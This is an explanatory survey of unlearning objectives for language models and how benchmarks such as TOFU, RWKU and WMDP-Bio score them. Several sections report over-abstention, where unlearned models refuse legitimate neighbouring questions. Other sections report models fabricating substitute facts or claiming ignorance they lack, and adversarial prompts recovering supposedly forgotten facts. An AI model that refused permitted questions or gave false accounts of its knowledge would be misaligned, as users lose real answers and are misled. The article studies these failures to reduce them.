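# Unlearning objectives that aim to avoid hallucination and needless refusal in language models

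## What goes wrong when a language model is trained to forget?

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Each fact it learns is spread over billions of numerical parameters and mixed with everything else, so a developer cannot find the fact and delete it. Unlearning methods instead train the finished model a little further, with an objective meant to remove certain answers and leave the rest unchanged.

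People want language models to forget things mostly for legal or safety reasons. Models memorize some of their training data, including social security numbers and passages from novels. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have personal data deleted, and authors may want their books removed from a model. A model trained on enough biology might also help someone overcome an obstacle to making a weapon. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) adds two more reasons, which are that users withdraw consent and content policies change. It also uses unlearning to remove false facts that a model has already learned, which is a different task from preventing unlearning itself from producing new ones.

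The forget set is the examples whose content the model should lose, and the retain set is the examples whose content it should keep. Under the strict aim in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the unlearned model should behave like a model trained on the retain set alone. Researchers can easily build this reference model in a small experiment, but the cost of building one for a large commercial model is the reason for trying unlearning.

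Yao and colleagues set a lower standard. They only want the reply to a forget question to be far from the original reply, and they would accept nonsense or blank space, because they think one harmful reply can destroy the trust that many good ones have earned. Much of the disagreement over what counts as a fault comes from this choice of standard.

### A forget term and a retain term

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, the ordinary loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that answer. The loss is near zero when the model is almost certain to give the answer, and large when the answer is improbable. Most unlearning objectives add two such quantities together:

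$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + w \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $D_r$ is the retain set, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $w$ is a weight the developer chooses. The retain term is ordinary training on material the model should keep. Some methods instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a penalty that grows as the model's predictions on the retain set move further from the original model's.

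The retain term offers limited protection. To reduce computation, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) drew only one retain example for every forget example, so a small set of questions had to represent everything the model knew. Methods with a retain term still did better in its tests than methods without one.

### Gradient ascent

The oldest choice for the forget term is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed:

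$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set. Minimizing this pushes the probability of the original answers down. It amounts to climbing the ordinary loss instead of descending it, hence the name gradient ascent, and the idea is that running training backwards on some examples should roughly undo what training forwards on them did. When developers add the retain term, the combination goes by the name gradient difference.

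Gradient ascent raises the ordinary loss on an answer, and that loss has no upper limit. It is about 14 when the answer's probability is one in a million and about 28 when it is one in a trillion. Going from the first probability to the second makes no practical difference, but the objective still rewards it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning*, trace the exploding updates they saw in gradient ascent to this missing bound.

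Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small classifier. Once the classifier has stopped predicting the label it should forget, the gradient, meaning the direction and size of the next adjustment to the parameters, should be close to zero. Under gradient ascent it stays the same size, so each further step moves the model as far as the last one did. They call the result catastrophic collapse. In their language-model runs, similarity to the retrained reference model improved briefly and then fell, while performance on everything else dropped quickly to zero.

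A retain term works against the forget term, and the two can cancel each other out. Pan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to stop giving harmful replies, using a weighted sum of gradient ascent and retain terms. About 20% of the updates conflicted in direction with the forget term, and about 22% conflicted with the KL penalty.

### Preferences, and negative preference optimization

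A gentler forget term came out of a technique for training chat models on comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a loss, DPO for short, for data in which each question $x$ comes with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). Write $\pi_0$ for a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

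with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each fraction compares an answer's probability now with its probability at the start. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains ground on the dispreferred one, and once the gap is wide there is little left to win by widening it. The constant $\beta$ sets how soon that levelling-off comes.

In unlearning, the original answer is the dispreferred response. The developer then has to supply the preferred response, or positive target, that the model should give instead. This may be a refusal target such as "I don't know", or an alternative answer that is specific and plausible but differs from the forgotten fact.

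Zhang and colleagues left the preferred place empty. Deleting the $y_w$ term from DPO, and doubling the constant in front, gives negative preference optimization (NPO):

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This quantity cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, example by example, by a weight:

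$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.18, and one that has fallen to a hundredth gets about 0.02. Examples the model has already forgotten therefore have little further effect on training. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 even as an answer's probability falls, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

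Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic-regression model, the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof doesn't cover language models, but it fits their experiments on them, where NPO runs levelled off after several passes through the data and gradient-ascent runs did not.

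Both objectives are still the usual baselines. *Confess What You Know* (2026) treats four objectives as representative of the field: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and training on "I don't know" answers.

### One question, four replies

Tomasin Okell is an invented potter whose email address a model learned from an old web page. She asks for it to be removed. The forget set contains the question "What is Tomasin Okell's email address?" with her real address as the answer. The replies below are also invented, but each imitates a failure that researchers have recorded.

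| Training so far | Reply about Okell's address | Reply to "Who painted *Guernica*?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | t.okell@example.org | Pablo Picasso |
| Gradient ascent, run too long | at at at at at at | Picasso at at at |
| NPO with a retain term | tomasin@example.net (no such address) | Pablo Picasso |
| "I don't know" as the target | I don't know. | I don't know. |

The string of "at"s follows an example in *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts a leaked address with the nonsense that a badly unlearned model may produce. Maini and colleagues got a sentence about an author's future plans that trailed off into "running running running". Stopping earlier does not easily solve the problem. Yao and colleagues ran gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, to remove harmful replies. After some 200 batches, the model still gave harmful replies, even though its loss on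 them had passed 60, high enough to suggest thorough forgetting. After about 1,000 batches, the harmful replies had gone, but the model also answered ordinary trivia questions with nonsense.

The model now produces gibberish instead of Okell's address, which counts as success by the looser standard of Yao and colleagues. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason she might still object. A model with no training data about a person still replies in normal sentences, so gibberish in response to one particular name reveals that somebody has tampered with the model's knowledge of that name. This gives an attacker a clue about whose data the developer removed.

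The invented address is harder to notice because it looks like any other address. It is a hallucination, a fluent and confident answer that is false. NPO lowers the probability of the real address but doesn't specify which answers should become more likely instead. Zhang and colleagues report that NPO with a retain term answers forget questions in the usual sentence patterns with the wrong facts filled in. They count this in its favour, since a model that had never seen the data would guess in much the same way. Yao and colleagues prefer no answer to a wrong one. They object to an earlier attempt at unlearning the Harry Potter books because it could leave a model describing Harry Potter as an actor or a writer. The first view is the one consistent with the strict standard, but that doesn't help a person whose real address happens to match the invented one.

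A refusal target such as "I don't know" is neither gibberish nor false, but training on it leads to over-abstention, where the model claims ignorance about things it could and should answer. This happens because the refusal spreads beyond the questions used in training. Maini and colleagues tried this kind of target with a hundred wordings of "I do not know the answer". Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way, with or without DPO, gave "I don't know" or a similar reply even to commonsense questions. In Okell's case, the model would also decline to say who runs the neighbouring pottery or what Okell herself makes. Legitimate questions like these, which are close to the forget questions, are called boundary questions.

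### How researchers measure it

Several of the test beds below use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer reappears in the model's reply. Its recall version takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. A low score on forget questions should mean that the model has forgotten the answer. Xu and colleagues point out that ROUGE-L gives every word equal weight. If the reference is "Okell's email address is" followed by the real address, a reply with the same four words and an invented address scores 0.8, counting by whole words, even though it doesn't reveal the real address. A reply that only repeats the word "at" scores zero, which is the best possible score on a forget question.

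**TOFU** (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is a benchmark by Maini and colleagues. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto standard for language models. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers first train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers know exactly where the model learned about them, and they can build the retrained reference model by leaving the chosen authors out.

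TOFU has two main scores. One of them, *model utility*, covers the authors the model should remember, real authors, and general facts about the world. For each group, it uses the probability of the right answer, the ROUGE-L score, and a measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer over wrong ones. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine results, which drops close to zero if any one of them does.

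*Forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference model. For each forget question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer, adjusting for length. If an author writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might be romance. A model that has learned the fact tends to give a low ratio. They then apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. By convention, forgetting is said to have worked if the p-value is above 0.05, because the test has found no significant difference between the two models. A value of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the knowledge is gone. Passing on the 1% task, which has 40 questions, is also weaker evidence than passing on the 10% task, which has 400.

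None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried passed even on the 1% task, and some models were producing gibberish after two passes through the forget set. In one run with gradient difference, scores fell sharply on the other fictitious authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. NPO did much better. With a retain term, it was the only method in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues that passed on the 10% task while keeping most of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that raising the weight on the retain term from 0 to 2 also improved forget quality, though raising it further made forget quality worse. They guess that the retain term preserves the form of an ordinary answer while NPO removes the particular fact.

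These scores miss the faults that matter here because neither measures how the model answers questions about the forget set. Forget quality is computed from the probabilities of sentences written in advance, and model utility leaves out the forget set. Mekala and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-4o mini, judge whether replies to forget questions were sensible and consistent with the question. On the 10% task, NPO had a forget quality of 0.68 and a model utility of 0.64, both excellent, but the judge scored it 0.20, compared with 1.0 for the retrained reference model. Gradient difference also kept its model utility at 0.64, but the judge scored it 0.01.

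**KnowUnDo** tests whether a model can forget some things about a person or book while keeping others. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,059 privacy questions about 60 fictitious authors. The model should forget each author's email, home address and parents, but still know their name, genre, birth details and awards. Another 1,590 questions concern 30 books. Requests to rewrite or extend a book's story belong to the forget set, but requests for a review do not. The paper reports the share of forget questions that the model no longer answers correctly (Unlearn Success) and the share of retain questions that it still does (Retention Success). Gradient ascent scored well on Unlearn Success but badly on Retention Success.

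Xu and colleagues ran the privacy half on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with GPT-4o grading fluency from 1 to 5. The original model scored 4.90 on the forget questions. Gradient ascent with an ordinary retain term scored 1.01, and NPO with the same term scored 1.12. Swapping that term for the KL penalty raised NPO's score to 4.65, but the model then kept the right answer on only 35% of the retain questions, against 98% before unlearning, so most of that fluent text was wrong or irrelevant.

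**RWKU** (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 famous people whom a model already knows from its original training. It supplies only the name of the person to forget, with no forget set or retain set to train on, and suggests having the model write its own texts about the person and then unlearning those. Its 13,131 forget questions include plain questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences, but more than half are adversarial, such as role-play prompts meant to coax the answer out. Another 11,379 neighbour questions cover things closely linked to the person, which the model should still know. Models that seemed to have forgotten when asked directly often revealed the facts under adversarial or fill-in-the-blank questions, and they also lost some of their knowledge of the neighbours. RWKU has no retrained reference model to compare against, because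 nobody can retrain such a model on data that excludes every text mentioning these people.

**WMDP-Bio** is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions (*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, 2025), each with four options, so guessing gives 25%. The forget set consists of scientific papers instead of question-answer pairs. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) follows the common setup, which uses Wikipedia text as the retain set and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to test whether the model keeps its general knowledge. A good result is a WMDP-Bio score near 25% with MMLU unchanged. A score well below 25% would be suspicious, since a model has to recognize the right option to avoid it.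 Because the model only picks among four options, the score cannot show whether it would answer the same question in its own words with a refusal, a falsehood or repeated tokens.

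## What should a model say when asked about something it has forgotten?

A model that has forgotten Tomasin Okell's email address still has to reply when somebody asks for it. Gradient ascent and NPO don't specify what that reply should be, a problem that Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) also criticize in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishable Deletion* how this leads to gibberish or invented facts. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so any probability removed from the old answer moves to other tokens, and the objective doesn't control which ones.

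Newer objectives specify the model's reply in advance, but researchers disagree about what it should be. The table gives an invented example of each of the four main proposals.

| What the model should do | Reply about Okell's address |
|---|---|
| Behave like the retrained reference model | tomasin@example.net (a guess) |
| Give a relevant answer that reveals nothing | You can reach her through the usual online channels. |
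| Refuse plainly | I'm sorry, I can't help with questions about Tomasin Okell. |
| Admit ignorance, and keep to it | I don't know her email address. (And the same when asked again.) |

The model's reply affects the person asking, Okell herself, and anyone trying to find out what the developer deleted, and a reply that is good for one of them can be bad for another.

### Guess, as a model without the data would

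Under the strict aim of unlearning, the model should say whatever the retrained reference model would say. Mekala and colleagues built alternate preference optimization (AltPO) around this aim, training a model to prefer alternative answers to questions about the forgotten material. They want these answers to be coherent and sensible, and accept that they may be hallucinated.

The reference model seems to hallucinate confidently. On the 10% TOFU task, Mekala and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to its replies to forget questions. It was 0.99 for the model trained on the fictitious authors and 0.89 for the reference model, which was never trained on them. Some of the questions may give away part of the answer, but on the rest the reference model must have been guessing.

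The main advantage of this target is secrecy. If the unlearned model replies exactly as a model without the data would, no one can tell from its replies that anything was deleted. But the user gets a false address and has no reason to doubt it. Okell may be harmed too. A misdirected email does her little harm, but suppose the old web page had reported a lawsuit that she won. The unlearned model might plausibly say she lost it, and a deletion made at her request would then have replaced a true claim with a defamatory one.

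Mekala and colleagues recognize the risk of misinformation. They train on several alternative answers to each question so that the model becomes less sure of any one of them, and they suggest that developers could then filter out low-confidence replies. They leave open whether "I don't know" would be a better reply than the reference model's guess, and propose that developers decide this after unlearning.

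Matching the reference model doesn't guarantee that the address stays hidden, either. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out that a retrained model can still answer a question about the forgotten data if the same information appears elsewhere in its training data. If a craft fair's website also lists Okell's address and nobody has asked to remove that page, a model that has unlearned the first page perfectly may still give out the address.

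### Answer the question, but leave out the private part

Xu and colleagues, whose ReLearn method trains the model on harmless answers, say a good reply should contain none of the forgotten content, be relevant to the question, and be fluent. In their example, a user asks how fans can contact a woman called Priya Gupta, and the model should reply that they can use conventional electronic communication channels, without giving her address. The replies used for training must also introduce no new sensitive content, which should rule out an invented address that might belong to somebody else.

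A vague reply protects Okell well, since the model gives out neither her real address nor a false one. It is less useful to the user, because it looks like an answer but doesn't make clear that the model lacks the address, so the user may well rephrase the question and try again. Vagueness also sounds natural for contact details, but "some time in the last century" is a strange answer when someone asks for a birth year.

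The vague reply doesn't fit the standard that Xu and colleagues set, which is that a well-unlearned model should behave as if it had never encountered the forgotten knowledge. A model that had never encountered Priya Gupta would probably guess at an address or say that it had no information about her. The vague reply is arguably better than a guess or gibberish, but a model that turns vague only about certain people may stand out.

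### Refuse plainly

In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat refusal as the goal of unlearning and use reinforcement learning to teach it. Ideally, the model should almost always refuse forget questions and almost always give informative answers to everything else. Like Mekala and colleagues, they worry that odd replies reveal the unlearning. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is at least clear.

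The method in *BLADE* (2026) sometimes answers questions about forgotten material with strings that aren't language. The paper defends this by arguing that a plausible wrong answer may mislead people, while an obviously empty one shows them that the knowledge is missing. It adds that a developer could easily convert the strings into a standard "I don't know" afterwards. *BLADE* and *RULE* disagree about such replies mostly because *BLADE* is concerned with a user who believes a falsehood, while *RULE* is also concerned with an attacker who notices something strange.

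A plain refusal can itself reveal information. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that an unusual refusal can disclose whose data a developer removed, or a sensitive connection such as that between a patient and psychiatric care. The reward in *RULE* adds to this problem. For a forget question, half of the reward depends on whether the reply matches a refusal template and half on whether it names the person. The reply "I can't help with questions about Tomasin Okell" is clear, but it also suggests that someone has put Okell on a list of people to forget.

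Unlearning can leave detectable traces even when a model doesn't refuse. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell unlearned models from the originals, and report over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. For one 34-billion-parameter model, a standard measure of fluency could not distinguish the two versions' replies to ordinary exam questions. On models unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal states on the material to be forgotten, the classifiers did much better with access to those states than with the text alone. These experiments used RMU and NPO, so they don't show whether refusals are easier or harder to detect. The classifiers also reveal only that a model has been through unlearning, which is much less damaging to Okell than revealing that the deletion concerned her.

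The other cost of refusal is over-abstention, where a model also refuses questions it should answer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues saw it after refusal training alone, which is why *RULE* has a further stage. The method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains a model to reply "No idea" to forget questions. When the researchers asked the model 400 questions on neighbouring topics, each in ten wordings, it gave a refusal or a string of repeated refusal words 4.2% of the time. The rate varied by topic. It was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The 400 questions came from the retain material used in training, so the rate could be higher for questions the model had not trained on.

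### Admit ignorance, and keep to it

"I don't know" is a claim about the model's knowledge, and it is false if the model still holds the information it was meant to forget, such as a person's address. A refusal like "I can't help with that" can be true either way, because it doesn't describe what the model knows.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds its definition of honest unlearning around this question. The model must first have forgotten the material and remained generally useful. It should then be honest about what it retains, and acknowledge its limits in a stable and consistent way when asked about what it has forgotten. The definition draws on two ideas from earlier work on honesty in language models, self-knowledge (recognizing what the model does and doesn't know) and self-expression (conveying this reliably).

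Under this definition, a reply to a forget question is dishonest if it does any of the following:

- confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge;
- fabricates an explanation or a substitute fact in its place;
- expresses uncertainty or refuses, but abandons that position when the user rewords the question or asks a mild follow-up.

The rule against substitutes applies directly to alternative answers. Gu and colleagues argue that a made-up answer misleads users more than open uncertainty does. Their example is Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of severe cardiovascular risks. After unlearning with RMU, a model gave a fabricated description of the drug. Someone who found an old packet would be much better off if the model said "I don't know".

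The consistency rule covers only factual and high-risk questions, so a model that writes two different poems on request isn't being dishonest. Gu and colleagues test the rule by asking again after a refusal and counting how often the refusal holds. The test is meant to reflect ordinary users, so passing it doesn't mean the model would withstand a determined attacker. Their experiments also use only the WMDP benchmark, where the forgotten material is hazardous biology. They don't test wrong answers about people, which can be defamatory, so the case for applying the rule to personal data rests more on argument than on their results.

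Chen, Wen and colleagues propose a similar standard, which they call honest ignorance, for models that handle images as well as text. They write $A_\theta(x) = 1$ when the model appropriately abstains on question $x$ and 0 otherwise, and ask for

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[A_\theta(x)] \to 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[A_\theta(x)] \to 0$$

so that the model abstains on the forget set and answers on the retain set. General performance should stay the same. They also require that, in a multiple-choice test with no option to refuse, the model should not consistently rank the right answer first or last. Always ranking it last would preserve the secret in reverse, because anyone who noticed the pattern could read the answer off it. This condition matters because it makes the "I don't know" true.

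The main objection is that answering honestly may make it easier to tell that a model has undergone unlearning. TOFU's reference model guesses about authors it was not trained on. If a model guesses about every other little-known potter and answers "I don't know" only about Okell, that answer singles her out. The problem would shrink if the model gave the same answer about everyone it has no information on, but that means changing its behavior well beyond the forget set.

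### Does a refusal count as unlearning?

Yoon and colleagues think that most of this isn't unlearning at all. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce slightly different models, and the definition therefore compares distributions of models:

$$\text{Dist}\big(P(\Theta'),\, P(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

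Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is the retrained reference model, $P$ is the distribution over possible outcomes, Dist measures the difference between two distributions, and $\tau$ is the largest difference allowed. The comparison may be of parameters or of behaviour. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical.

On this view, gradient ascent and NPO are forms of output suppression, training on replacement answers is knowledge editing, and training a model to refuse is a kind of alignment, meaning it brings the model's behaviour into line with a policy. AltPO is hard to classify because it trains on replacement answers, but Mekala and colleagues judge the result against a retrained model, the comparison Yoon and colleagues ask for.

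Their best argument concerns skills. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. The model could refuse every question in that collection and still be better at mathematics because of it. If a model trained without the solutions would lack that skill, the data still influences the model, and a test that only checks for refusals would miss this. They also observe that many requests to forget depend on a policy choice about what the request covers. "Forget Stephen King" might cover his life, his novels or the films based on them, and a dataset can't determine which.

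People who care mainly about safe behaviour have a good reply, much of which Yoon and colleagues give themselves. In many uses the danger is that users could get the information out of the model, so unlearning should be judged by whether they can. Retraining the largest models just to check is too expensive. Most importantly, the retrained model may behave badly. Suppose that a model trained without a set of hazardous biology papers could still answer a dangerous question by combining facts from textbooks. An unlearned model that did the same would meet the strict definition without being any safer.

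Yoon and colleagues accept that retrained models can hallucinate or reveal the answer, and that preventing disclosure is often enough when the goal is to control outputs. They say preventing disclosure is a different goal that needs its own name and tests. When retraining is impossible, they recommend using an explicitly stated substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data. They would also accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided each has a fixed standard of evidence.

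That compromise seems right. The word matters less than the tests, but it still matters, because a person who hears that a company has "unlearned" her data could reasonably think the company did more than train the model to decline her question.

### Which reply suits which purpose?

For **privacy deletion**, comparison with a retrained model is the right test of whether the data's influence has gone, but the retrained model's guesses are a poor guide to what the model should say about a real person. It is safer for Okell if the model admits ignorance than if it invents a fact, and it should do so in the same words it uses for any stranger. For contact details, a developer could go further and have the model decline to give out any private person's address, so that declining to give Okell's reveals nothing about her.

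Copyright requests usually concern a text that the public knows exists, and often a public dispute, so there is less need to hide the deletion. Broad refusals do more harm here, because readers have good reasons to ask about a book's themes or reception. The best reply to such questions is a relevant answer that leaves out the protected passages, while a refusal makes sense for a request to recite them. If the complaint is that the developer trained on the work at all, good replies aren't enough, and the standard is again a model retrained without the work.

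Unlearning hazardous knowledge should not aim to reproduce the retrained model, which might still help somebody do harm. Invented answers are also dangerous when the subject is a drug or a pathogen, so it is better for the model to consistently refuse or say it doesn't know. The developer has little reason to hide that it removed the material, although Chen, Pal and colleagues note that knowing this could help attackers decide which models to target. The model also needs to have actually forgotten the material. Yang and colleagues object to systems that detect forbidden questions but leave the model's parameters unchanged, because an attacker could still extract the knowledge.

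## Can learning a harmless answer take the place of suppressing the real one?

Once developers have chosen a good reply, they still have to train the model to give it. One option is to use the reply as ordinary training data and never suppress the old answer. ReLearn, by Xu and colleagues, takes this approach. They gave up on suppression because of where the probability taken from the old answer went.

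### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose a model is about to write Tomasin Okell's email address. It gives the correct next token a probability of 90% and a capitalized version of that token 8%, while all other tokens share the remaining 2%. Training then cuts the correct token to 10%. If the other tokens keep their proportions, the capitalized version rises to 72%. Email systems generally ignore capitalization, so the capitalized address would still reach her.

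Xu and colleagues call this the probability seesaw. They compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning on KnowUnDo. The original Llama 2 model often had several strong candidates. After NPO, the second most likely token became the most likely, and it can be just as sensitive. Gradient ascent also pushed down the other likely tokens, so the probability shifted to random ones. Gemma 2, a small Google model, usually had a single strong candidate, so suppressing it led straight to random tokens.

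Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, explain why close variants gain first. A model computes its probabilities from a score for each possible next token. Write $p_y$ for the probability of the token to be forgotten and $p_v$ for that of any other token. If a gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ acted directly on the scores $z$, it would change them by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\, p_v$$

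When suppression lowers a token's probability, each of the other tokens gains probability in proportion to what it already has. The most likely alternatives to a memorized answer tend to be rewordings of it, so the rewordings gain the most probability. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect.

To test it, they sampled many replies from a model trained on TOFU and sorted them by probability. Another language model judged the most likely replies to be closest in meaning to the original answers. Both gradient ascent and NPO raised the probability of these replies early in training. Gradient ascent later wrecked the model, but under NPO these replies stayed likely, and the NPO model's replies remained closer to the original answers than those of the retrained reference model.

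One of their examples concerns a fictitious author who writes in English. After NPO, the model still answered correctly, "She mainly writes in English," even though its ROUGE-L score had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20, which would suggest forgetting. English is an easy guess, so this example proves little by itself. In another reply, the model gave the exact title of an invented novel, *The Village That Vanished*, which is harder to explain as a guess.

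NPO produced gibberish in Xu and colleagues' experiments, wrong facts in Zhang and colleagues', and the right facts in new words in Li and colleagues'. Training strength and the choice of retain term probably account for much of the difference. Still, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports positive probing scores at successive stages of NPO training on TOFU, and presents them as evidence that NPO moves the model towards a stable target even though the objective doesn't specify one.

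Li and colleagues respond by suppressing more. One version of their method also penalizes the model's most likely alternative tokens at each position. The other samples whole replies that the model is confident in and adds them to the forget set. On TOFU's 10% task with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the sampling version did slightly better than NPO, scoring 0.64 on an aggregate of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for retraining. The advantage was clearer on WMDP-Bio. Both methods brought accuracy there close to the level of guessing, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58% before unlearning to 54% with the new method and 44% with NPO.

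Li and colleagues have weaker evidence that the replies themselves improved. The judge's instructions count a similarity score of 5 as a success, but also define 5 as identical in meaning to the forgotten answer. They also treat high scores as a sign of leakage in one comparison and of good forgetting in another.

The sample replies also show the limits of suppressing more answers without supplying a new one. Blocking the rewordings removes one bad outcome, but the model still has to generate a reply. The token version's reply contained an invented fact, that the author who writes in English wrote in "the Taiwanese dialect". The sampling version answered the same question with a long, garbled sentence.

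### ReLearn, step by step

ReLearn trains the model to give harmless answers in place of the real ones, using new training data written by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. Xu and colleagues give the example of a question about a fictitious author, "What is Isabella Marquez's email address?" The original answer, which the model is meant to forget, gives the address in full.

DeepSeek-V3 first rewrites the question in four ways, so that the model being trained doesn't learn to respond to only one wording. It then writes a new answer to each version, using the original answer to identify what to leave out. The answers below are condensed.

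| Kind of variant | New question | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: other words | "Can you tell me Isabella Marquez's email address?" | People can reach her by electronic message, at an address in a standard format associated with her name. |
| Contextual: added detail | The same question, about her work account at "XYZ Corporation" | The company's official channels or directory usually have contact details. |
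| Noise: typing errors | "WhaT iz Isabella Marquez's email addres?" | Send the message through a designated electronic correspondence portal. |
| Logical: a different angle | "What contact information does Isabella Marquez have that includes her email address?" | Her contact details are available through official channels. |

The instructions call for answers that sound professional and stay on topic but omit names, dates, places and anything a reader could act on. DeepSeek-V3 then checks each answer for privacy leaks, reasoning step by step before replying yes or no. The prompt classifies an author's name, genre, birth date and awards as public, and email addresses, home addresses and parents' names as private. If an answer fails, the process generates another.

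The check covers only whether an answer reveals something private, not whether it is true. The model learns that official channels hold Marquez's contact details, though nobody has established that such channels exist. The first answer in the table also hints, correctly, that her address is built from her name, which would be a useful clue for Okell.

Next, the process splits each new answer in two to make a sentence-completion exercise. Given "Isabella Marquez can be reached through", the model has to learn to continue with "conventional electronic communication channels". Without such exercises, it might learn to be vague only when asked a question, and still fill in the address when given half a sentence.

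Xu and colleagues then mix in an equal quantity of general questions and answers from two public datasets, to stop the model becoming vague about everything. Training minimizes three terms, all with the same weight:

$$L_{\text{ReLearn}} = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde D_f \cup D_g}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{new answers and general data}} \;\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{retain set}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big)\big]}_{\text{stay close to the original}}$$

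Here $\tilde D_f$ is the set of new answers and completions, $D_g$ is the general data, and the last term is the KL penalty on the retain set.

The real address doesn't appear in ReLearn's loss. Training raises the probability of the vague answer the developer chose, which lowers the probability of other answers, including the address. This avoids the runaway updates of gradient ascent, because the loss on the new answers cannot fall below zero. But since nothing directly penalizes the address, it could still be the most likely continuation if a user steers the model past the vague opening, for example by supplying the first few letters of the address.

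### What counts as forgotten

Xu and colleagues devised two measures to improve on ROUGE-L by focusing on the important words. For each question, DeepSeek-V3 extracts the key entities, such as names, places and addresses, from the reference answer and the model's reply. The entity coverage $E$ is the share of the reference's entities that also appear in the reply. A separate model judges whether the reply and the reference contradict each other.

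The Knowledge Forgetting Rate (KFR) is the share of forget questions for which $E$ is below 0.3 or the reply contradicts the reference. The Knowledge Retention Rate (KRR) is the share of retain questions for which $E$ is above 0.3 and the reply does not contradict the reference.

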